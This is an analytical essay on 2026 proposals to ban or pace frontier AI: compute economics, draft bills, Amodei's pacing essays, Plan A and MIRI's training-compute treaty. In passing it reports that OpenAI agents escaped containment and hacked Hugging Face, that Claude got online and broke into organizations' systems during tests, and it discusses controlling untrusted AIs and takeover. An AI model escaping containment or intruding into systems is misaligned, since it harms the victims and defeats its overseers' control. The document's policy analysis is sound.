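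Research and development uses about a fifth of the world's AI computation. The share could easily be an eighth or a quarter, because Epoch AI is unsure how Google and Meta allocate their chips and how many of the chips sold were already running. The final training runs that produce released models used about 12% of research and development computation at the Chinese developer MiniMax, leaving out its video models, and Epoch AI found a similar proportion at OpenAI. At that rate, final runs would use only about 2% of the world total. The rest of the development computation goes to experiments, failed attempts and other preparation.

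These figures support the claim that most AI computation is not frontier development, but the support is weaker for new investment than for existing chips. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and these growth rates continue, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A ban would therefore affect a larger share of AI investment the longer governments waited.

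### The same chips and the same customers

Opponents of separate treatment object that frontier development and other AI work use the same hardware. xAI used its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models until 2026, when it agreed to rent the whole building, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. A bank that lends for such a building can't know whether it will be used for customer service or for the next frontier model, and that use may change before the loan is repaid.

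Supporters can reply that this flexibility would make a ban cheaper. Companies that had to stop training could use the same chips to serve customers, who are currently plentiful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough capacity. If OpenAI stopped all research and doubled the computing available to its users, customers would take up the extra capacity in less than four months at that rate of demand growth.

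That probably overstates how easily the industry would adjust. Demand has grown so fast partly because the models have improved so much, and nobody knows how quickly it would grow if they stopped improving. Demand seems unlikely to stop, since businesses are still learning what to do with existing models. But a company that ordered five years' worth of data centers expecting continual progress could end up with too many.

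Flexible use creates a more awkward problem when AI does AI research. An insurer and a frontier developer can run the same model, the insurer to read claims and the developer to design a successor. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", so that its models increasingly improve themselves. A rule that exempted all inference would allow much of this work, but one that covered all inference would also apply to the insurer, so lawmakers would have to distinguish between uses by their purpose.

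Another objection is that customers pay for the next model. Anyone who subscribes to Claude helps to fund frontier research, and nobody can buy shares only in the part of Anthropic that serves existing models. How much of the cost customers cover varies between companies. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts reported in the press and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so it needed outside capital to cover most of its costs. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs from revenue. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

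I don't think this defeats the distinction, because a rule can restrict an activity without tracing the money behind it. A government can forbid a chemical company to make nerve gas without knowing which fertilizer sales would have paid for it. If the rule works, the company has to spend its fertilizer profits on something else.

### Valuations that assume better models

Even a rule that left every existing data center running could do serious financial damage. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if they expect a lot of growth. Mills notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that the company acknowledged in its filing that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's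 estimate. That is around 11 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere.

A ban might also shrink the profits from existing models. Today a leading developer can charge more because its competitors are behind. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the best freely available models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If a ban capped capability but let other developers catch up to the cap, customers would soon have several similar models to choose from, and prices would probably fall. Users would keep the benefits of existing AI, but shareholders in the leading companies would lose money.

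The losses would reach other investors too. In the third quarter, four of the five big spenders spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneezed, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". Tomic was talking about investments that fail to pay off, but a ban could have the same effect.

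Supporters can partly answer concerns about a fall in share prices. It wouldn't destroy the chips or the models, and some of the lost value would be expected profit from putting other people at risk. Governments could soften the shock by announcing the rule in advance and giving companies time to renegotiate contracts. But a recession would hurt people who never owned AI shares, and advance notice would give developers a reason to rush. It would be much easier to exempt other AI investment from the rule than to shield it from the market's reaction.

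### Five ways to act on the difference

A prohibition is the most direct instrument. Aguirre would put hard caps on the computation used for any AI system and leave companies free to compete below them. Investors would know what they could no longer fund, although the effect would depend on where legislators set the caps. Licensing is more flexible. Under Aguirre's tiered scheme, developers of weaker systems would only have to notify a regulator, while developers of the most capable systems would have to provide numerical guarantees of safety before they began development, which none of them can do today.

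A tax is the textbook remedy for an external cost. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments charge people for the harm they cause others, so that they would take it into account. A government could tax computation for frontier research and exempt computation for customers. But it would need to know the probability of catastrophe to set the rate. In the example above, the right tax on a single training run would be $8 trillion, which would amount to a ban. A tax of a few percent would raise money but leave most of the risk in place.

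Under liability law, courts decide what developers must pay after harm occurs. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so that victims would not have to prove negligence, and he would make executives personally liable in some cases. A developer could avoid the stricter standard by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This rule would separate frontier from ordinary AI quite neatly, and it could take effect before regulators had written detailed standards. According to natezsharpe, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, also favors liability or hardware controls, because regulation is often slow and may focus on training when inference matters too.

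Nobody can sue after human extinction, however, and a company can't pay damages larger than its assets. Liability would work mainly by making developers more careful about smaller disasters. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, and wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work while governments build a proper regulator.

Disclosure to investors is the mildest of the five, and Anthropic's filing shows its limits. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Mills calls the disclosure unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. Either way, securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares, and most of the people at risk from a superintelligence are not shareholders.

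Aguirre proposes a more useful kind of disclosure, which would require large developers to report to a regulator, every quarter at first, how much computation they use to train and run their models. Outsiders now piece this together from leaks, court testimony and electricity figures. Without such reports, a government could hardly tax or cap frontier development separately from other AI investment.

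### A bill that does not draw the line

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, six months before he proposed a ban on superintelligence. The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. But it covers facilities for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, so it treats a data center that runs customer-service chatbots the same way as one that trains a frontier model.

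The definition also includes any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling, whether or not its computers run AI. A large new supercomputer for weather forecasting could qualify.

The bill would leave existing data centers alone. OpenAI could go on training more capable models with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025, as long as nobody upgraded the buildings. With capacity fixed, it would have to choose between doing research and serving customers, and it might well choose research. But a hospital that wanted a new data center to run an existing model would have to wait.

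The conditions for ending the moratorium show that Sanders was concerned about more than extinction. Congress would first have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, create union jobs and get local consent. The bill would also block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The difference between training and inference hardly matters to someone worried about electricity bills, because both use power.

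The bill would be easier to enforce than a rule aimed at frontier development, because an inspector can see a construction site. It would also slow the growth in computing power that frontier developers rely on. But it would do so by holding back the ordinary investment that Aguirre wants to protect, and it would allow the most dangerous work to continue in existing buildings.

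## The case against a ban, and the proposals to slow down instead

Opponents of a ban disagree with one another about the danger. Some think superintelligence is far off, or that ordinary precautions will contain whatever the companies build. Others, including the head of Anthropic, think AI could cause a catastrophe but want development to continue more slowly.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against the premise of a ban in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions have to change along with it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, quotes the essay at length and disputes six of its claims in a reply titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

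Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave outside the laboratory. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

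They expect similar limits on how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but the same process took over two decades for self-driving cars, because they practice on roads where mistakes can hurt people. AI would be slow to learn drug testing and economic policy for the same reason.

On this view, a more capable model in a laboratory does little harm until people put it to use, so a ban on development targets the wrong stage. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit AI systems' access, monitor them, and make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. These measures don't require anyone to solve alignment, just as a bank can limit the damage a dishonest clerk could do without knowing which clerks are honest.

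The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious users, and that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate how much has changed. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

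The group's more important reply is that hospitals hardly matter to the argument, because an AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its newest model to design the next one. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of driving software may reflect how inefficiently AI learned more than any natural limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, without a sudden takeoff. The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will be continuous, but argues that continuous change can still be very fast.

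The events of 2026 don't settle this dispute. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was extraordinary, but a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt hurts nobody, so mathematics is closer to chess than to driving. The claim that risk comes mainly from deployment has held up less well, because Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems during the developers' own tests, not while working for customers.

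Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is reasonable in Anthropic's case, since Claude got online through a configuration error that ordinary security work could have caught. OpenAI's case is harder to explain this way because its agents escaped containment themselves. Good engineering can probably control models like today's, but whether it would control a model better at finding security flaws than the people who built its container is much less clear.

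### Jet engines in the 1920s

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, has compared regulating superintelligence today with regulating jet airliners in the 1920s, when nobody knew how to build one. Engineers later made jets very safe by refining real engines over decades, which they couldn't have done before jets existed. LeCun also thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and have little understanding of the physical world.

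Dario Amodei used to hold a similar view about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks the models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. LeCun doubts that they are the right kind of system to study.

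The comparison with aviation fails because people might not be able to learn from an AI accident. Investigators made flying safer partly by studying crashes, but supporters of a ban fear an AI accident that would leave nobody alive to investigate it.

If LeCun is right, nobody is close to building superintelligence, so a law that banned only that would do very little harm for now. Any wider rule that legislators added as a safety margin would do more harm, because it would stop useful work on models that were never going to become dangerous.

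The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is also a longstanding critic of language models but reaches a different conclusion about policy. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and that May he asked a Senate committee for safety reviews before wide release, like those for new drugs, and for an agency that could recall a harmful system. He supports a temporary pause and a regulator but opposes a permanent ban that one country imposes on itself. This position makes sense for someone unsure where the technology is heading, because an agency can respond to what models turn out to do.

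### What Anthropic has delayed

Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

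His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training.

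On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and its protection against theft of the model's parameters. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

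Anthropic took several other steps:

- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop later ones.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and other safety-related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

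Under a ban that spared ordinary AI investment, customers could keep using the current Claude models, but Anthropic would not be preparing a replacement.

### Six weeks that become two or three days

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes this figure from the group's computer model, which projects when AI will reach particular levels of ability under different policies. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

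The number is small mainly because Anthropic is not stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving training methods and running experiments, and the January run will benefit from what they find. Competitors have not agreed to wait. Anthropic can therefore lose a good part of its lead while the delay gives everyone else almost no extra time.

In the same model, the 14-day wait matters more because it applies again with each new system. If it stayed in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that longer wait raises the median delays to about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work.

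Lifland gets those longer delays by generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and he stresses that the possible outcomes vary widely. The figures also depend on the group's view of how AI research will speed up, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The figures are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. They suggest that delaying a single training run has little effect, and that slowing every cycle has more.

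Even the longer wait is far shorter than the AI Futures Project thinks necessary. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes one or two extra years will help a great deal. Lifland expects the job to take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful management will be enough.

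### Why Anthropic won't stop alone

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he names no test that would show this.

Amodei also thinks a company at the frontier can improve its rivals' behavior. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field makes this work better but also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic helps drive the race to superintelligence and its own safety standards are still badly inadequate.

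Roger Dearnaley made the case for staying in with some illustrative numbers, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 60% if a competitor does. Suppose also that Anthropic has an even chance of being first if it continues. Then:

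chance of a good outcome if Anthropic continues = ½ × 80% + ½ × 60% = 70%

chance of a good outcome if Anthropic stops = 60%

Continuing looks better, but Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race. Nobody knows how much the added pressure lowers the two chances. If it takes ten percentage points off both, the first figure falls to 60% and the advantage disappears.

Either way, the calculation compares one company stopping with one company continuing, so it isn't an argument against a rule that stops them all, which is what supporters of a ban want. To oppose such a rule, Amodei has to rely on his other claims, that a general halt can't be achieved and that the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk.

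### A power to block new models

Amodei rejects a ban, but the laws he wants come closer to one than that suggests. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Under his proposals, governments could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him proposing to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

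If no company could show those improvements, a regulator with this power could stop frontier development indefinitely. But a company could continue until the regulator objected, whereas a conditional ban would stop it from the start. This difference matters a great deal if regulators are slow or can't tell whether a model is safe.

Amodei considers an alternative, capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but he prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers caps because judging whether a model is safe involves contested decisions that current science can't resolve. A cap doesn't require that judgment, but it holds back careful and careless companies equally.

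Other critics object that the proposals come from AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself. The companies also want an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse. A statutory ban or cap would not require the exemption, because legislators would set the limit instead of the companies negotiating one.

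### Superintelligence in 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios in *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

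In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, then bring nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. Companies go on training and selling models, but only up to a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
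2. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans.
3. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside sealed data centers, where other AIs and people watch them.
4. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that they have solved the problem, development continues to superintelligence.

The third stage relies on much the same idea as Narayanan and Kapoor's, that people can get useful work from a system they don't fully trust by controlling what it can do. Alexander thinks this could work for human-level systems but not for a superintelligence, so the plan stops before superintelligence.

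Alexander argues that the plan needs a target date mainly because treaties don't last. New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. A country might also have hidden some chips, and better methods will eventually let people build dangerous AI on modest hardware. A longer delay also extends the time humanity faces the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without advanced AI to help. He concludes that governments have decades at most and should use the time to finish the alignment work.

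This is a serious objection to a ban with no end date, but it points to a weakness in Plan A too. Nobody can promise that alignment will take only ten years. If it takes thirty, the two governments will have to maintain a treaty that its designers expect to fail.

The scenario also depends on wise American leadership, which its authors assume rather than predict. Paul Roetzer, quoted by SmarterX, said the plan "sounds great" but doubted that it was the viable option. The scenario's economics are also hard to believe. An annual payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices, and Alexander himself calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy".

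The group is open to a halt. Its alternatives to Plan A include Plan S, a global moratorium, and Lifland would accept either plan as the basis of an international deal. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as competition with China allowed.

### The rules that already exist

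The United States neither bans frontier AI development nor legally limits its speed. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general because, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

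*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the commitments include independent audits and protection against models entering systems they shouldn't, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire outside auditors.

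All of this is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to make the framework binding.

State laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

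These laws would give regulators much better information about frontier development, which would be useful under almost any later policy. But a company that has filed the right documents can still train a more capable model. The penalties are also small for the largest firms. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and at its May revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much in about 11 minutes. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees.

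### Who would hold the power?

Some opponents fear what governments would do with the power to enforce a ban. Officials would have to know where powerful chips were and what people were running on them, and to police ideas if the ban also covered research. Narayanan and Kapoor add that keeping AI in a few supposedly safe hands concentrates power and leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. Even Alexander, who wants a long delay, accepts that completely stopping improvements in chips and methods could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

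Supporters can answer that the present race also concentrates power, and that this looks more dangerous than an inspector having a list of chip owners. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that if a company aligned a superintelligence, a handful of people, or one person, might control the only such systems for months. Some of the choices then open to them would amount to taking over the world.

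How much power a ban would give governments depends largely on whether they have to obey it themselves. If they do, nobody gets to own a superintelligence, and governments mostly gain the power to inspect data centers. If armies and intelligence agencies are exempt, the ban takes the technology away from companies but leaves it with the people who already have the weapons. Restrictions on research are worrying in either case, because a conversation or a notebook could be evidence of a violation.

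Plan A deals with only part of this. It would make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no single firm could dominate. But the US and Chinese governments would jointly control the supply of chips, and other countries would have little say. Around 2040, the two governments would also hand final control over their nuclear weapons to AI systems they believed to be aligned, which some people would consider the outcome a ban is supposed to prevent.

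### Computing power stored up for later

Another objection is that a pause could make dangerous AI arrive more abruptly. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving methods while nobody was allowed to train a larger model. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods.

The world's AI computing power and the efficiency of training methods have each been growing about threefold a year. If both trends continued through a pause of *n* years, and the largest training run kept its share of the world's computing:

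growth in the effective size of the largest possible run = 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ = 9ⁿ

After six months, as in the 2023 proposal, the increase would be threefold, and after two years it would be 81-fold. Developers who made that increase in one jump would skip several intermediate models. Without a pause, they might have reached the same point anyway, but they would have built those models first and could have learned something from each about what was going wrong.

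The calculation is close to a worst case, because a pause on frontier development would remove one reason to buy chips, and a ban on some research would slow the improvement in methods. Companies also couldn't make good use of 81 times as much effective computation on the day the pause ended, since large training runs need months of preparation and testing.

But leaving ordinary AI investment alone makes the problem worse. If companies can keep building data centers to serve customers, the stock of chips keeps growing, and those chips can train a frontier model when the rule ends. Supporters who want to protect that investment must either accept a larger reserve of computing power or limit global chip production.

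The most practical remedy is to end the pause gradually. Under Plan A the ceiling on capability rises in steps, so developers still have to work through the intermediate models and can stop if one of them misbehaves. This only works if the pause ends as planned. If the treaty collapsed, every country could start its largest possible run at once, and the jump in capability would be bigger the longer the treaty had lasted.

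## What the draft bans prohibit and whether the line holds

A ban's wording largely determines whether it can stop frontier development and spare ordinary AI. By the end of 2026, three drafts were detailed enough to examine: MIRI's treaty, a bill in the US Congress and a bill in the UK Parliament. MIRI's treaty would limit how much computation a developer may use in training. The two bills would prohibit systems with certain abilities, regardless of how much computation went into them.

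### MIRI's limits on training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and would be monitored, while smaller runs would need no permission. Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Without it, a company could keep improving a finished model indefinitely.

These limits are low by the industry's standards. On the earlier assumptions about the H100, a four-month run would need roughly this many chips:

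- 10²² FLOP: two or three
- 10²³ FLOP: 24
- 10²⁴ FLOP: 240
- 10²⁷ FLOP: 240,000

A university department could afford three H100s.

People could go on using models that already exist, including those far above the limit. An insurer could also fine-tune one, since the separate limit for post-training implies that inspectors would count such a run on its own. For a model with 10¹² parameters and 100 million tokens of insurance claims, the computation is about:

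6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is 6% of the level at which monitoring begins. Replacing the model would be much harder, because nobody could train a successor of the same size from scratch once it became outdated. The post-training limit would allow about 17 billion tokens of new text, less than a thousandth of what a model that size might originally have been trained on.

The draft also exempts safe, application-specific work such as self-driving cars. A computation limit needs exemptions like this because it applies regardless of a project's purpose. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale, which is just over the limit. Someone would have to decide whether such a model counts as safe and narrow, which is difficult because the ability to design proteins might also help someone make a biological weapon.

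Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. They would allow changes to it during negotiations and after the treaty took effect.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. Other powerful countries could join the council later. Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. That is sensible because AI moves fast, but it leaves most of the world bound by limits that two governments set.

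The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include:

- an alignment field with a record, over several years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single development project that the whole world can monitor

World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. This is more specific than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose only conditions were scientific consensus and public support. But the council would still have to judge what counts as a strong field or an established consensus, and its first two members would each have commercial and military reasons to want a particular answer.

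### Which models fall on which side

Other thresholds are up to a thousand times higher. Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP. Two existing laws, the EU's AI Act (as passed in 2024) and California's SB 53, use figures in between to decide which models carry extra safety duties, not to ban any.

| Threshold (training FLOP) | Proposal or law | Consequence of exceeding it | Models below | Models above |
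|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³), Llama 2 70B (8 × 10²³) | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra safety duties | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Prohibition | Grok 4 | No published figures |

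Scher and colleagues give the totals for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The totals for GPT-3 and the Llama models come from applying the rule of thumb for training computation to the sizes their developers published. Those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by outsiders and could be wrong by a fair margin.

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and both are far behind the frontier at the end of 2026. Most people would call a business that adapts such models ordinary AI. Under MIRI's draft the business could continue, but nobody could legally train either model again from scratch. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore push new general-purpose models back to a size that leading companies passed years ago, which goes well beyond freezing the frontier.

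Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't affect ordinary developers, but it may do little to restrain the leading ones. A training run that size would occupy about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5 would exceed the cap, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training totals. If Mythos 5 was below it, the cap would have permitted a model that broke into real companies during a test.

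### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September, and it became S. 5493 in the Senate.

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

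*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes that the department monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

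The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who liked the pause could prolong it for years by leaving the department half-staffed, while one who disliked it could end it within months by having officials write weak rules.

In September, the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

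Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. That makes some kind of AI law more likely, but S. 5493 will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

### "Match or exceed"

Sanders and Casar have described the systems they want to ban in different ways. The 3 September summary defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could easily be modified to reach that level. A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the Associated Press and Roll Call both reported a definition based on exceeding human cognition,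 with no mention of matching it.

The two definitions differ roughly as AGI differs from superintelligence. Axios noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. If Greg Brockman was right that Astra might count as AGI, the first definition could have made it illegal at release, and the new department would have had to supervise its destruction. OpenAI would have a better defense under the second definition.

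Comparing a system with human ability wouldn't fully settle whether a ban applies, because "human" could mean an average adult or the best specialist in each field. A model that translates dozens of languages, writes software and proves theorems already exceeds any one person's range, though it may still fail at tasks an office assistant finds easy. A prosecutor could cite the successes as evidence that the ban covers the model, and the company's lawyers could cite the failures in its defense. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids much of this ambiguity by requiring a system to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but a law written that way might not apply until very late in AI development.

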